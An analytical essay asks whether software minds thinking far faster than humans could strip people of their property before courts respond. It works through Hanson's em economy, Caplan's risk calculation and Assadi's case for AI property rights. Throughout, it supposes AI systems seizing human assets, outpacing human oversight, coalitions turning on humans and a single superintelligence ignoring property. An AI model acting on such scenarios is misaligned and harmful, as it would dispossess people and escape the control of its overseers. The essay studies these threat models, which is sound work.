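# Machine speed and human property: could people be expropriated before they can respond?

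## The question, and what speed and expropriation mean

Software may one day do the thinking that human brains do, many times faster. People would then share an economy with minds that can do years' worth of planning, trading and bargaining while a person sleeps. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes one such economy in detail. Software copies of human brains do nearly all the work, and ordinary people, who can no longer earn wages, live on what they own. Some of his readers doubted that ordinary people would keep their property for long.

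Suppose a retired schoolteacher lives on a pension from shares, in a society of software minds that think 1,000 times faster than she does. Her broker's records suddenly show that the shares belong to someone else. She sues, and a year later a court with human judges rules in her favour. In that year, each software mind has had the equivalent of 1,000 years to think. The software minds could have sold the shares on, wound up the companies that bought them and rewritten the rules for share registers. Even if the judgment is correct, there may be nothing left for her to recover. Could people in general lose their property this way before courts, markets and governments react?

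The story makes three large assumptions. The first is that the court runs at human speed, although a society of fast minds would presumably want fast courts. The second is that somebody would find it easier to take the teacher's shares than to buy them. The third is that she would lose them overnight, when she might instead keep every share while the rest of the economy outgrew her holdings. Writers on the subject disagree about all three, and they also mean different things by "fast".

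### Human time and machine time

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish objective time, which clocks measure, from subjective time, which depends on how fast a mind runs. Subjective time in this sense is different from how long time feels. A stimulant can make an hour feel long, but the brain still computes at about its usual rate. For questions of property, more useful terms are human time, the calendar time in which people and their institutions live and react, and machine time, which is measured by how much thinking a fast system does. The speed-up is the ratio of machine time to human time. At a speed-up of 1,000 (usually written 1,000x), one second of human time contains about 17 minutes of machine time.

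| Speed-up | One calendar day holds | One calendar month holds | One calendar year holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 10 days | 10 months | 10 years |
| 1,000x | 2.7 years | 83 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000,000x | 2,700 years | 83,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

Published versions of these figures are often slightly too high. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, credits a 1,000x mind with more than three years of thought a day, and Hanson himself, on The Jim Rutt Show, rounded the thinking it does in a month up to a century. The bottom row of the table deserves more suspicion than the others. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think a million-fold speed-up is physically possible because neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second and pass signals at roughly half a millionth of the speed of light, but this does not show that anyone could build or afford a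 mind that fast.

A legal time period has to be measured on one of these clocks. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether a court that sentences a software mind to four years in prison means four calendar years, which might be millennia for the prisoner, or four years of the prisoner's own time, which might pass in a couple of days. Property law raises the same difficulty, for example in the notice that a company must give before a shareholder vote. Thirty calendar days' notice gives a 1,000x mind 82 years of its own time, while thirty days of machine time would give the teacher 43 minutes.

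### Fast minds, fast growth and fast transitions

"Fast" can describe how quickly a mind thinks, how quickly an economy grows, or how quickly work passes from humans to machines. Economists usually express growth as a doubling time, which is how long an economy takes to double its output. The transition to machine work runs from when machines do a small part of all paid work to when they do nearly all of it, and its length is measured in human time.

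Hanson expects fast economic growth to come from factories that can make workers, not from the speed of the workers' minds. He expects the hardware cost of running a mind to rise in proportion to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. A budget that pays for one mind at 1,000x would therefore also pay for a thousand minds at human speed, and either would do roughly the same total hours of work per day. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said that the time it takes to produce more people limits growth today, when the world economy doubles about every 15 years. If factories could produce workers as quickly as machines, he estimates that the economy would double about every month.

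So a population of software minds that all ran at human speed could still double its economy every month, and none of them would have more time to think than the teacher's lawyer has. Conversely, if 1,000x minds worked in an economy whose power plants and mines took years to build, growth would stay slow while the minds had centuries to consider who owns what. Even monthly doubling would seem slow to 1,000x minds, because it comes to growth of about 0.8 per cent per year of machine time.

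Brain copies need cheap computers, good scans and accurate models of brain cells, and Hanson argues that the length of the transition depends on which of these arrives last. If computers come last, people can see the change coming and it spreads over a broad period, presumably because computing gets cheaper gradually. If scans come last, the change is abrupt but expected. If cell models come last, it is abrupt and a surprise. How fast the copies will eventually think does not affect the length of the transition. In *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about AI systems that are not brain copies, machines go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks in about a year. *AI 2027* describes that pace as roughly a median guess and one five times slower or faster as plausible, so it is weak evidence for any particular length.

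Thinking speed determines how much the teacher's opponents can do while her lawsuit is pending, and growth determines how quickly her holding can shrink relative to everyone else's. The length of the transition determines how long she has to buy assets before her wages disappear, and how long a legislature has to write rules.

### Many copies are not one fast mind

Copying software adds workers without making any of them faster, though people sometimes count a thousand copies as a thousand-fold speed-up. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one would. Working in parallel also requires communication and a task that can be split into parts. A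 thousand human-speed lawyers could read a thousand boxes of documents in a day, but they could not finish a negotiation that quickly if each offer depended on the reply to the last.

*AI 2027* uses invented numbers to illustrate the gap between the amount of coding work AI does and the progress that results. Its fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a coding system, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million at normal speed. Yet the company's progress in designing algorithms becomes only four times as fast, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding.

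Copying is still formidable. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that, given enough hardware, a population of digital minds could double within minutes or hours. But the teacher can respond to each move the copies make, even though they outnumber her, whereas a fast mind may have made most of its moves before she learns of the first.

An organisation is much slower than its members when it has to work out a new response. *Superintelligence 5* observes that a shop assistant can stop a thief at once only because the company worked out months or years earlier what assistants should do. This delay lengthens the response time of human courts and governments, meaning the human time from the start of an event until people have noticed it, decided what to do and acted. It should also slow the institutions of fast minds, so a parliament whose members think 1,000 times faster than humans would probably not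 legislate 1,000 times faster than a human one.

### Seizure, legal change and dilution

Expropriation means taking property against its owners' will, by force, fraud or a change in the law. The theft of the teacher's shares is a case of seizure, in which somebody breaks the rules by hacking a register or threatening its keeper, and the remedy is to enforce the rules.

When the law changes, there may be no rule left to enforce. Legislatures often tax people and redefine property, so whether a change amounts to expropriation is a matter of degree, and speed can greatly affect that degree. Suppose the fast majority adopts a wealth tax of 1 per cent a year, which looks mild to them because they count the years in machine time. At 1,000x, the tax falls due a thousand times in one calendar year and leaves 0.004 per cent of a holding that earns nothing. Even if the teacher's shares doubled every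 month along with the economy, she would end the year with less than a fifth of what she had at the start.

Hanson discusses rules that could disadvantage the teacher, although he proposes them for other reasons. He thinks one vote for each software mind would work badly, but votes in proportion to speed look feasible. If such a system covered humans too, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would get 1,000 votes to the teacher's one. He also expects patents to be among the assets humans live on, but suggests that the new society may protect them with liability rules instead of property rules. Others could then use an invention without the owner's consent as long as they paid compensation.

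Dilution is a fall in an owner's share of all wealth that happens without anyone taking anything from her. Suppose the economy doubles twelve times in a year, becoming 4,096 times larger, while the teacher's shares double only six times. She is now 64 times richer, but her share of the world's wealth is a sixty-fourth of what it was. Dilution is not expropriation, and a court would have nothing to put right. It can still hurt her when she has to bid against richer parties for things such as land.

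Owners can also lose control of their property while keeping legal title to it. Bryan Caplan, an economist who reviewed the book for Econlib (2016), argued that if humans own the wealth of Hanson's world, they will be "ultimately in charge", as shareholders are today. In a comment under the review, Hanson replied to a reader who expected humans to control the software minds. He said that control is not always easy, and pointed to how much "control" stockholders have over public firms. Shareholders would presumably be in a weaker position if managers ran a thousand times faster than they did.

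### Hanson's scenario

Hanson calls his brain copies emulations, or "ems". Engineers make one by scanning a particular human brain in fine detail and running a model of its cells and connections on a computer. If the scan and the cell models are good enough, the em behaves as that person would. It can do the person's job, and its employer can run as many copies as it has hardware for. Employers pick the few hundred most productive people and copy them in enormous numbers. The competition drives wages down towards the cost of renting the hardware, far below what a human needs to live on.

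The typical em runs at about 1,000x. io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* reports from an interview with Hanson that he expects minds to grow inflexible after a few centuries of experience at most, and that he picks a speed at which a working career fits within one doubling of the economy. Slower ems would have their jobs change in mid-career. The 1,000x figure therefore follows from the monthly doubling, not from an estimate of what computers could manage, so anyone who doubts that growth rate has a reason to doubt the typical speed too. If the economy doubled once a year, the same reasoning would give a typical speed of roughly 80x to 100x.

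The estimated growth rate is based on how long today's factories would need to reproduce their own mass, and on past eras, in which farming sped up growth over foraging and industry sped it up again. Hanson concedes in his book, as quoted by Econlib, that this historical pattern is "only a weak clue". The same pattern suggests to him that the em era would last a year or two of human time before something else replaced it. That is long enough for one or two lawsuits like the teacher's, while a typical em would experience one or two thousand years.

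Humans in this world live on income from property such as stocks, bonds, real estate or patents. io9 reported Hanson's view that those without such assets may or may not receive charity. The scenario includes dilution from the start, since total human wealth rises fast but falls as a share of all wealth. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that humans could for a while own most of the em world. He called it "a reasonable hope" that they would keep it, because they would share laws and markets with ems, but he claimed to know little about what would follow the era. Caplan had objected that even a tiny risk of expropriation in each em generation adds up to a large one within a single human year.

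### AI systems that are not emulations

Nobody has emulated a human brain. The AI systems that companies use today are programs trained on data, not copies of people. Some workplaces already use them routinely. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, worked with agents daily and used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

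Hanson expected the opposite order of events, with other kinds of AI less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had come in twenty years, and they typically answered five to ten per cent of the way to human ability. At that rate, the whole journey would take two to four centuries. Progress so far better fits the prediction of Jim Rutt, Hanson's host on The Jim Rutt Show, that ordinary software would reach human ability first. Rutt reasoned that each improvement in software is worth money at once, whereas a brain copy is worth little until it is nearly complete.

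Much of the argument also applies to AI systems that are not brain emulations. The conversions between human and machine time hold for any system that does the same thinking faster, whether or not it experiences anything. They are harder to apply to an AI system because a single speed-up will not describe it. It may read a contract a thousand times faster than a lawyer but be no faster at judging whether the other side is bluffing. The argument about growth requires workers that factories can produce, whether or not they began as brain scans. If such workers become cheap enough, human wages fall and people depend on their assets, as in Hanson's book.

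Arguments that rely on the humanity of ems apply poorly to AI systems. An em remembers being a person, may have human friends and relatives, and may own property it hopes to retire on. An AI system might have none of these ties to the existing order, which removes one reason to expect restraint. It might also want no wealth for itself, in which case the teacher's opponent in the lawsuit would be another person, or a company, with much faster software than hers.

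## The argument that fast minds would seize human property within a few human years

Two arguments lead to this conclusion, and people often treat them as one. The first is that fast minds would complete a seizure before any human had responded. To do that, they would have to be quicker than the teacher's bank, her lawyer and the police. The second is that a society of fast minds gets through so much of its own history in each calendar year that even an unlikely seizure becomes likely before long. This accumulated risk would threaten the teacher even if every attempt on her shares were slow, public and very likely to fail, because there would be so many attempts.

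### A race within one event

The worry is more than half a century older than Hanson's book. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people could lose effective control of machines by reacting too slowly, even if the machines were no more intelligent than their owners. He imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt under a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off at any time, but he did not know he needed to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because he has no sense of where his limbs are. Noticing the problem may well take longer than any other part of the response.

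AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, which concerns threats to human survival, makes the same point using a car's stopping distance. A car travels some way before the driver touches the brake, so even perfect brakes cannot prevent a crash that happens before then.

For property, a seizure wins the race if

*T*/*s* + *P* < *R*

Here *T* is the thinking time the seizure requires, measured in machine time, *s* is the speed-up, *P* is the human time the physical steps take, and *R* is the human response time. Suppose a seizure takes two years of planning and then ten days of physical work, such as installing equipment or getting people into a building.

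| Speed-up | Two years of planning take | The whole seizure takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 730 days | 740 days |
| 10x | 73 days | 83 days |
| 100x | 7.3 days | 17.3 days |
| 1,000x | 17.5 hours | 10.7 days |
| 1,000,000x | 63 seconds | 10 days |

Increasing thinking speed from 10x to 100x saves more than two months, but increasing it from 1,000x to 1,000,000x saves less than a day, because by then the physical work takes up nearly all the time.

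The speed the thieves need depends heavily on who responds. If a court took a year to rule, as it did over the teacher's shares, a mind running at just over twice human speed would finish first. If a regulator could undo everything within thirty days, the thieves would need to run at about 37 times human speed. If people could respond within ten days, no speed-up would be enough. The kind of property also matters. A share is an entry in a register, which somebody with access can change in seconds, but a farm or a power station needs someone on site to run it. Writers disagree about how much fast minds could speed up such physical work.

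The inequality overstates the value of thinking speed in one respect. If the planning is hidden, nobody starts to respond until the physical work begins, and a patient human gang could also plan in secret for two years. Speed gives a clearer advantage once people have noticed. Suppose the teacher's bank blocks a transfer, and the thieves need six months of thought to find another route. The bank would have six months to prepare if the thieves were human, but less than four and a half hours if they thought 1,000 times faster. In an online discussion of AI risk, one commenter compared this to a war or a business rivalry in which one side gets only four days a year, which corresponds to a speed-up of about 90x. At 1,000x, the slow side would get less than nine hours a year.

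AI Impacts also lists counterarguments. One is that AI will probably speed up the detection of threats and the response to them, as well as the threats themselves, which would reduce *R* in the inequality. How much depends on who has to act. Software could freeze the teacher's account within a second of a suspicious transfer, but if only a human judge can order the return of her shares, that part of the response stays slow. Another counterargument is that civilisation's survival may never have depended much on deliberate steering, so losing the time to steer would matter less. This seems weaker for property, since a share has value only because courts and registrars deliberately enforce the claim.

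### How people look to a fast mind

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines speed superintelligence as a mind that can do what a human mind does, only much faster. In his examples, which Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, a brain emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At 1,000,000 times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

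Bostrom then imagines the 10,000x mind watching a human friend drop a teacup. The cup drifts towards the carpet for several hours while the friend slowly begins to look dismayed, and the fast mind has time to order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. "Several hours" is an overestimate, because a cup that falls one metre lands in less than half a second, or about 75 minutes for the fast mind. But the order for the new cup illustrates the physical delays in the race. If a courier brings the cup the next day, the fast mind will have waited 27 years.

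*Superintelligence 5* notes that a speed superintelligence might cope with such a slow world partly by being very small or by living in a virtual one. If so, fast minds would presumably be more interested in computers, electricity and financial claims than in household objects such as teacups. The teacher's pension could still be at risk, because it consists of financial claims.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses film to make people feel the difference in speed. *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI* quotes his argument that, because transistors can fire about ten million times faster than brain cells, digital minds may eventually run ten million times faster than people, who would look to them "like plants or rocks". Critch then shows his listener people in a subway, slowed to a hundredth of their real speed so that they barely move. He asks the listener to imagine AI systems all over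 the world making decisions among these people, with ten million years passing for the AI systems in one calendar year.

Critch turned to film because, in earlier conversations, people had asked him for a story of how AI goes wrong, thought of a way to block that particular story, and gone back to thinking there was no risk. The film gives them a reason to expect trouble that does not depend on any single story.

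When a reader asked how often he had tried this, Critch estimated about 30 people, about half of whom saw the film. He said they all seemed more thoughtful after he compared people to plants, and those who saw the film seemed to spend considerably more time thinking of their own examples of what could go wrong. These are Critch's impressions of his own conversations, and everyone heard the comparison with plants. They are at best weak evidence that the film persuades people, and no evidence that AI systems will be that fast.

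The film also shows a much smaller speed gap than the argument assumes. At ten million times human speed, a one-second pause would last 116 days for the machine. At the film's stated 100x, it lasts 100 seconds, and one viewer calculated from the frame rates that the true figure was nearer 26x. The ten-million figure compares the speeds of single components, but a mind needs many component operations to produce one thought. Critch could fairly reply that people already look almost frozen in the film, so his point does not depend on a gap anywhere near ten million.

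One commenter on his argument objected that the film encourages people to picture AI as a sped-up human mind, when an AI might divide the world into different concepts from ours. A sped-up human thief knows what ownership is and expects a lawsuit, so he could be deterred. An AI with other concepts might treat a share register as just another file to edit in pursuit of some other goal. So although the objection weakens the film as a picture of AI, it also makes the teacher's position look worse.

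The comparison with plants is also misleading because plants have no property to take, and their slowness is not the reason. Unlike people, plants cannot make contracts, set alarms or hire lawyers who think faster than they do. Human courts protect the property of patients in comas, who cannot respond at all, so people who cannot react in time lose what they own only if nobody else is willing and able to act for them.

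Other commenters asked what a fast AI could do that a human could not, if its physical steps took as long as anyone else's. One answer was that a mind running at 1,000x could hold a thousand phone calls at once, giving each person its full attention and checking facts before every sentence, and could hire some of those people to do physical work. This is plausible, but the people it hired would still travel and work at human speed, so hiring them would give the AI a way to carry out *P* without making *P* much shorter.

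### Risk that accumulates

In his Econlib review, Bryan Caplan argued against Hanson that even a small risk of expropriation in each generation of ems would add up quickly in human time. He supposed that each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity. Since ems live through millennia in one human year, he concluded that the chance of expropriation per human year was around 40 per cent.

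He did not show the working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let *p* be the chance of expropriation in one em generation, if it has not happened yet (statisticians call this a hazard rate). Assume that *p* never changes and that each generation is a fresh, independent chance. Humans then keep their property through one generation with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* generations with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that they lose it at some point is

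1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.5 per cent, the cumulative chance reaches 40 per cent after about 102 generations. At 25 years per generation, that takes 2,550 years, which fits Caplan's "millennia". But Hanson's typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it experiences only a thousand years, or 40 generations, in one human year. The chance per human year is then 18 per cent, less than half of Caplan's figure.

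The length of an em generation is unclear. Robin Hanson says in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that an em has a useful career of perhaps a century of its own time before it must retire to a slower speed. He also says that most ems are short-lived copies that last only a few hours before they end or retire, and the word "generation" hardly applies to these. Counting one long career as a generation lowers the risk further.

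| Em years per human year | Length of a generation | Generations per human year | Risk in one human year | Risk in two human years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 years | 10 | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 25 years | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 2,550 | 25 years | 102 | 40% | 64% |

If the em era lasts a year or two, the last column shows roughly the total risk. If it lasted longer, at 40 generations a year, the risk would pass 50% after about three and a half years.

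These corrections matter less than the value of *p*, which Caplan chose because it sounds small. Neither he nor anyone else has evidence for it. With 40 generations a year, a *p* of 5 per cent gives an 87 per cent chance of expropriation in one human year, while 0.05 per cent gives 2 per cent. To keep the risk to 1 per cent per human year, *p* would have to be about one in 4,000 per generation, or one in 100,000 per year of machine time. Recorded history is only about 5,000 years long, so no society's past could show that it was this safe. The most durable part of Caplan's argument seems to be that protection that looks excellent over one human lifetime may be poor over forty.

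Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, reach a similar conclusion without choosing a number for *p*. They argue that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept their historical frequency but ran on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausibly large number of them to live a normal lifespan. With one upheaval per century of machine time, a society running 1,000 times faster than humans would have ten per human year, and a person who lived to 80 would see 800. Whether upheavals would keep pace with machine time is disputed. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security requires an ultra-stable peace and equally stable social and economic protections.

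The assumption that each generation brings a fresh risk is also doubtful. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the ems will build a society that never expropriates anyone, and a 5 per cent chance that they will build a dangerous one with a 10 per cent risk of expropriation in each generation. The risk in the first generation is again 0.5 per cent. But the risk over 40 generations is only 4.9 per cent, and it can never exceed 5 per cent however fast the ems run, because only the dangerous society poses any risk. Each generation that passes without a seizure is evidence that the society is safe. A first-generation risk of 0.5 per cent can therefore lead to a large or a modest total risk, and Caplan's formula covers only the case in which the risk is renewed every generation.

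Caplan expects the risk to grow. In a short Econlib summary of his views, he argues that ems would develop a separate identity and separate social networks within a few of their own generations. Humans would be a small minority who held most of the wealth and contributed nothing to production. He calls them "true rentiers", people who live on income from property rather than work. If *p* started at 0.5 per cent and rose by a tenth of a percentage point each generation, the yearly risk at 1,000x would be 63 per cent instead of 18 per cent.

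The race also affects *p*, which depends on how often someone attempts a seizure and how often an attempt succeeds. Suppose fast minds make one attempt per century of their own time, which is ten per calendar year at 1,000x, and human defences stop 95 per cent of attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds within the year is still 40 per cent. In practice both sides would learn from failed attempts, but the attackers would have a hundred years of their own time to study each one, while the defenders would have about five weeks.

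### What Hanson and Caplan said to each other

Hanson replied that Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could. A "reasonable hope", he wrote, is "quite different from 'don't worry'", and he had few guarantees to give. He likewise admits in his book that it is hard to give much assurance that an em civilisation will remain stable over tens of thousands of em years, which is tens of calendar years for ems running at 1,000 times human speed.

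Hanson's reply addressed what he had promised but not Caplan's calculation. Caplan pointed this out in a rejoinder on Econlib. "Never mind 'guarantees'", he wrote, and asked Hanson to say whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why. He was right that the question was still open. But he also overstated his result by saying that humans were likely to be wiped out one year into the em era. His calculation had given a 40 per cent chance of expropriation, which is less than even and doesn't imply that people would be killed.

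Hanson could have questioned the number of generations or the assumption that each is an independent chance. He could also have argued that *p* is far below 0.5 per cent, since he believes that shared laws and social ties would make ems reluctant to attack humans. He would then have to show that the ties stay strong for forty generations. That is only one human year, but by the end of it the first ems' descendants might never have met a human.

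Caplan does not expect ems to seize anyone's property. He thinks employers would copy the most compliant people, and he ends his review on Econlib by saying that such ems would "pose no serious threat to mankind even in the long-run". He also thinks ems are very unlikely ever to exist, and finds it absurd that Hanson's economy would double every month. He uses the 40 per cent figure to pose a dilemma for Hanson, who predicts how ems would behave from what social scientists know about humans. Caplan argues that if ems are human enough for that method to work, they are also human enough to turn on a rich and idle minority. He thinks much of Hanson's detailed picture of em society is wrong if ems are instead docile enough to be safe.

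Hanson allows that ems may be somewhat more submissive than today's workers, but he finds extreme submission implausible. He points out that workers' submissiveness has varied a great deal, and that between about 1820 and 1850 men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week while remaining recognisably human. This view preserves his method, but it also means he cannot use docility to explain why *p* would be small.

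Docility would not necessarily protect the teacher either, because a docile em does what its employer wants, and the employer may want her shares. With a fast and obedient workforce, a human could take them before her bank responded, as easily as a rebellious em could. But the risk would accumulate differently, because the employer decides in human time whether to rob her. Forty generations of obedient ems would not give the employer forty separate occasions to change his mind.

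## The argument that shared property law would protect slow owners

Hanson's hope that humans would keep their property comes largely from a comparison with retired people. Today's workers outnumber retirees and produce nearly everything retirees consume. Workers could confiscate every pension by vote or by force, yet they hardly ever consider it. Hanson thinks this is partly because robbing retirees would shake the legal and financial system that workers rely on for their own wages and savings. If ems shared laws and markets with humans, he expects them to hold back for the same reason.

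Hanson had set out the general idea in 2009, in a blog post about robots called "Prefer Law to Values". He thought a person choosing a foreign country to retire to would care a good deal about whether its inhabitants stole, but would be unlikely to study surveys of their values. Everyone will be in that position once robots are far more capable than people. Hanson thought people could live well among such robots, however strange the robots' values, if the robots kept the peace with humans using the same law they used among themselves.

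The argument depends heavily on humans and fast minds sharing the same property law. Suppose a schoolteacher's shares are recorded in the same register as those of fast minds. A registrar who accepts a forged transfer of her shares shows every other holder that forgery works. If humans had a separate register, fast minds could let it decay at no risk to themselves.

### Why robbing humans might frighten everyone else

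Retired people have some protection from robbery because they have children and votes, and because nearly everyone who might rob them expects to retire. AI systems may have no such ties to humans. In *The case for AI property rights*, a blog post last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems would still have a reason to respect human property, even if they cared nothing for people. He sees secure property as a way for large numbers of strangers to coordinate, since they can plan, work and invest as long as they all expect existing titles to stand. If a coalition of AI systems robbed humans, each member would have to wonder whether the others would rob it next. Even a member that felt safe would suffer, because frightened owners work and invest less, which leaves less to buy.

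Assadi's main example is Alaska. Excluding federal property, its wealth is roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for each American who lives elsewhere. The law forbids the other 49 states to take it, but they have the votes to amend the Constitution, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi accepts that fondness for Alaskans explains some of their restraint, but he thinks the biggest reason is that nobody's property would look safe afterwards.

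Assadi's example of a government taking everything is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and suppressed private trade. In an interview with Daniel Filan on episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation did not cause all of this. A bigger difficulty is that the Bolsheviks robbed the people who were growing the food and running the factories. War Communism is good evidence that robbing producers wrecks production, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of robbing the teacher, who produces nothing.

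Assadi does not think people are born with respect for property. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm on hunter-gatherer bands, which use ridicule, ostracism and occasionally murder to make a successful hunter share his kill. If respect for property comes from the needs of a large economy, AI systems could acquire it without human instincts. His example is a paperclip maximiser, the standard thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is paperclips. It could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and it would compare how many it expected to get this way with how many it expected from a risky revolution.

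That comparison favours peace only if the AI can own something. Assadi therefore proposes that AI systems with lasting goals should be able to earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and hold property. He told AXRP that present systems such as Claude Opus 4.5 do not qualify. Humans would no longer own the AI systems that do qualify, but could still own land, data centres and the companies that build AI.

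Filan asked why a company would pay to build an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi answered that companies would have to build AI systems that chose to hand over their earnings, which would reward companies for getting AI goals right. Filan replied that a company able to do this could presumably make its AI do anything else the company wanted, so humans would hardly need property rights to protect them. Assadi agreed that this would be true if companies were sure to keep that control. But he expects the values of AI systems to drift as companies build and copy new versions, and he wants the property system to be in place before that happens. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, so he has a commercial interest in AI development going ahead.

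### Robbing only the useless

Filan's main objection on AXRP rests on the teacher being unproductive. Property rights are useful because they let productive agents plan and invest. If humans contribute nothing, AI systems could rob only those who do no useful work, and a working AI would have no reason to feel threatened. The other states cannot single out Alaskans in this way, because Alaskans are much like other Americans.

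Assadi replied that no AI could count on always being safe from expropriation. He imagined weak A systems, middling B systems and very capable C systems, all earning wages. The A systems are useful now, but if AI keeps improving, they will one day have savings and no job, as humans already do in this scenario. A rule that allowed the useless to be robbed would threaten those savings, so the A systems have a reason to oppose it while they still have some power.

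The fear of being next should restrain AI systems most when they replace one another quickly, because its strength depends on how soon they expect to be obsolete and how much they care about the future. Suppose an AI system discounts future losses by 5 per cent per year of machine time. If it expects to be obsolete in 25 such years, a loss then has just under 30 per cent of the weight of a loss today. If it expects to last 100 such years, the weight is below 1 per cent. The speed-up makes no difference, because obsolescence and discounting are both measured in machine time.

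The reply also requires later AI systems to treat A systems as A systems treated humans. Filan pointed out that humans do not act as if such precedents mattered, since they kill pigs even though sparing them might set a useful example for future AI. Assadi answered that most people have never imagined having a more powerful successor, whereas AI systems will know they have one coming. He also noted that animals kill one another and keep no agreement that humans could join. Both differences are real, but they only remove a counterexample, and nobody has yet observed an agent sparing the weak to influence its own successors.

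Filan then asked about AI systems so good that nothing could ever replace them. He supposed they did 60 per cent of all work, lesser AI systems did 40 per cent, and humans did none. Assadi answered that the lesser systems, seeing humans robbed, would expect the same treatment and refuse to work for their old wages, which could cost the best systems more than human property was worth. Filan objected that the best systems could seize the others' computers and run copies of themselves on them, something no human conqueror can do with land. Assadi thought the threatened systems might destroy their own computers first. They agreed it was an open question whether owners would make valuable computers hard to break.

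If everyone knows which generation of AI will be the last, the fear of being robbed next may stop protecting humans earlier than it seems. The last generation has no successor to fear. The one before it can expect to be robbed however well it treats humans, so it has no reason to treat them well either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation. This reasoning fails if nobody can tell which generation is the last, and Assadi suggested that changing fashions could make AI systems obsolete even after science had run out of discoveries.

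### Other lines that AI systems could draw

The present property system has the advantage that everyone already knows its boundaries, but AI systems might agree on different ones. Assadi considers three alternatives: a single superintelligence owns everything, only agents with superhuman powers of coordination have rights, or only AI systems have them.

Assadi concedes that a single superintelligence would defeat his argument. If one AI rapidly surpassed all of civilisation, it would have no partners to frighten and no economy to preserve. The usual reason for expecting this is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software and the better software speeds up further research, without new hardware. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort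 doubles. The process accelerates if *r* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

Assadi estimates from noisy data that there is perhaps a 50 per cent chance that *r* has recently been above 1. But recent research had growing supplies of computing power and data, whereas in an explosion the stock of chips would be fixed and AI systems would have to produce all their own data. He therefore gives a software intelligence explosion a 5–10 per cent chance, which is his personal judgement and not a result of the model.

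His condition concerns how suddenly AI overtakes people in calendar time, not how fast it thinks. A thousand rival AI systems could each run at 1,000 times human speed and still need a way to settle who owned what. But one AI that thought no faster than a person could ignore everybody's property if it had suddenly invented an irresistible weapon. On AXRP, Assadi extended the concession to a well-coordinated society of AI systems that quickly outgrew the rest of the world economy and no longer depended on it.

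One objection is that AI systems with superhuman powers of coordination could keep the peace among themselves without property law, so they could abandon it and rob everyone else. Assadi doubts that coordination problems would disappear. Even rational parties fail to agree when they cannot reveal their strength without losing an advantage, or cannot guarantee that they will keep the agreement later. AI systems might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it. He adds that unequal organisations coexist today. For example, Amazon does not seize the stock of a man who sells ice cream on a beach, though its systems are far beyond his understanding.

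The ice-cream seller is a weaker example than he seems, because Amazon is subject to courts and police stronger than it is, and its managers and customers are people like him. Filan instead compared humans to ants, which people do not trade with at all. Assadi, following Katja Grace, holds that people do not trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer, while humans can. Filan suspected that AI systems would one day have some form of cooperation as far beyond humans as trade is beyond ants. Neither could say what it would be, though Filan suggested running accurate simulations of a possible partner. If several such advances lie ahead, AI systems that have made one may still fear those that will make the next.

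The simplest line to draw would be between AI systems and humans. Assadi answers that most natural divisions never lead to war, and that future alliances may well mix humans with AI. He thinks the division becomes dangerous if humans deny AI systems any rights, since slave revolts have often ended in the indiscriminate killing of free people. This is his other reason for wanting AI systems to hold property.

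### What conquest shows

Assadi argues that few of history's many meetings between strong and weak peoples ended with the weak losing everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. He told AXRP that the Mongols considered killing the Chinese and turning the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them that taxing the Chinese would pay better.

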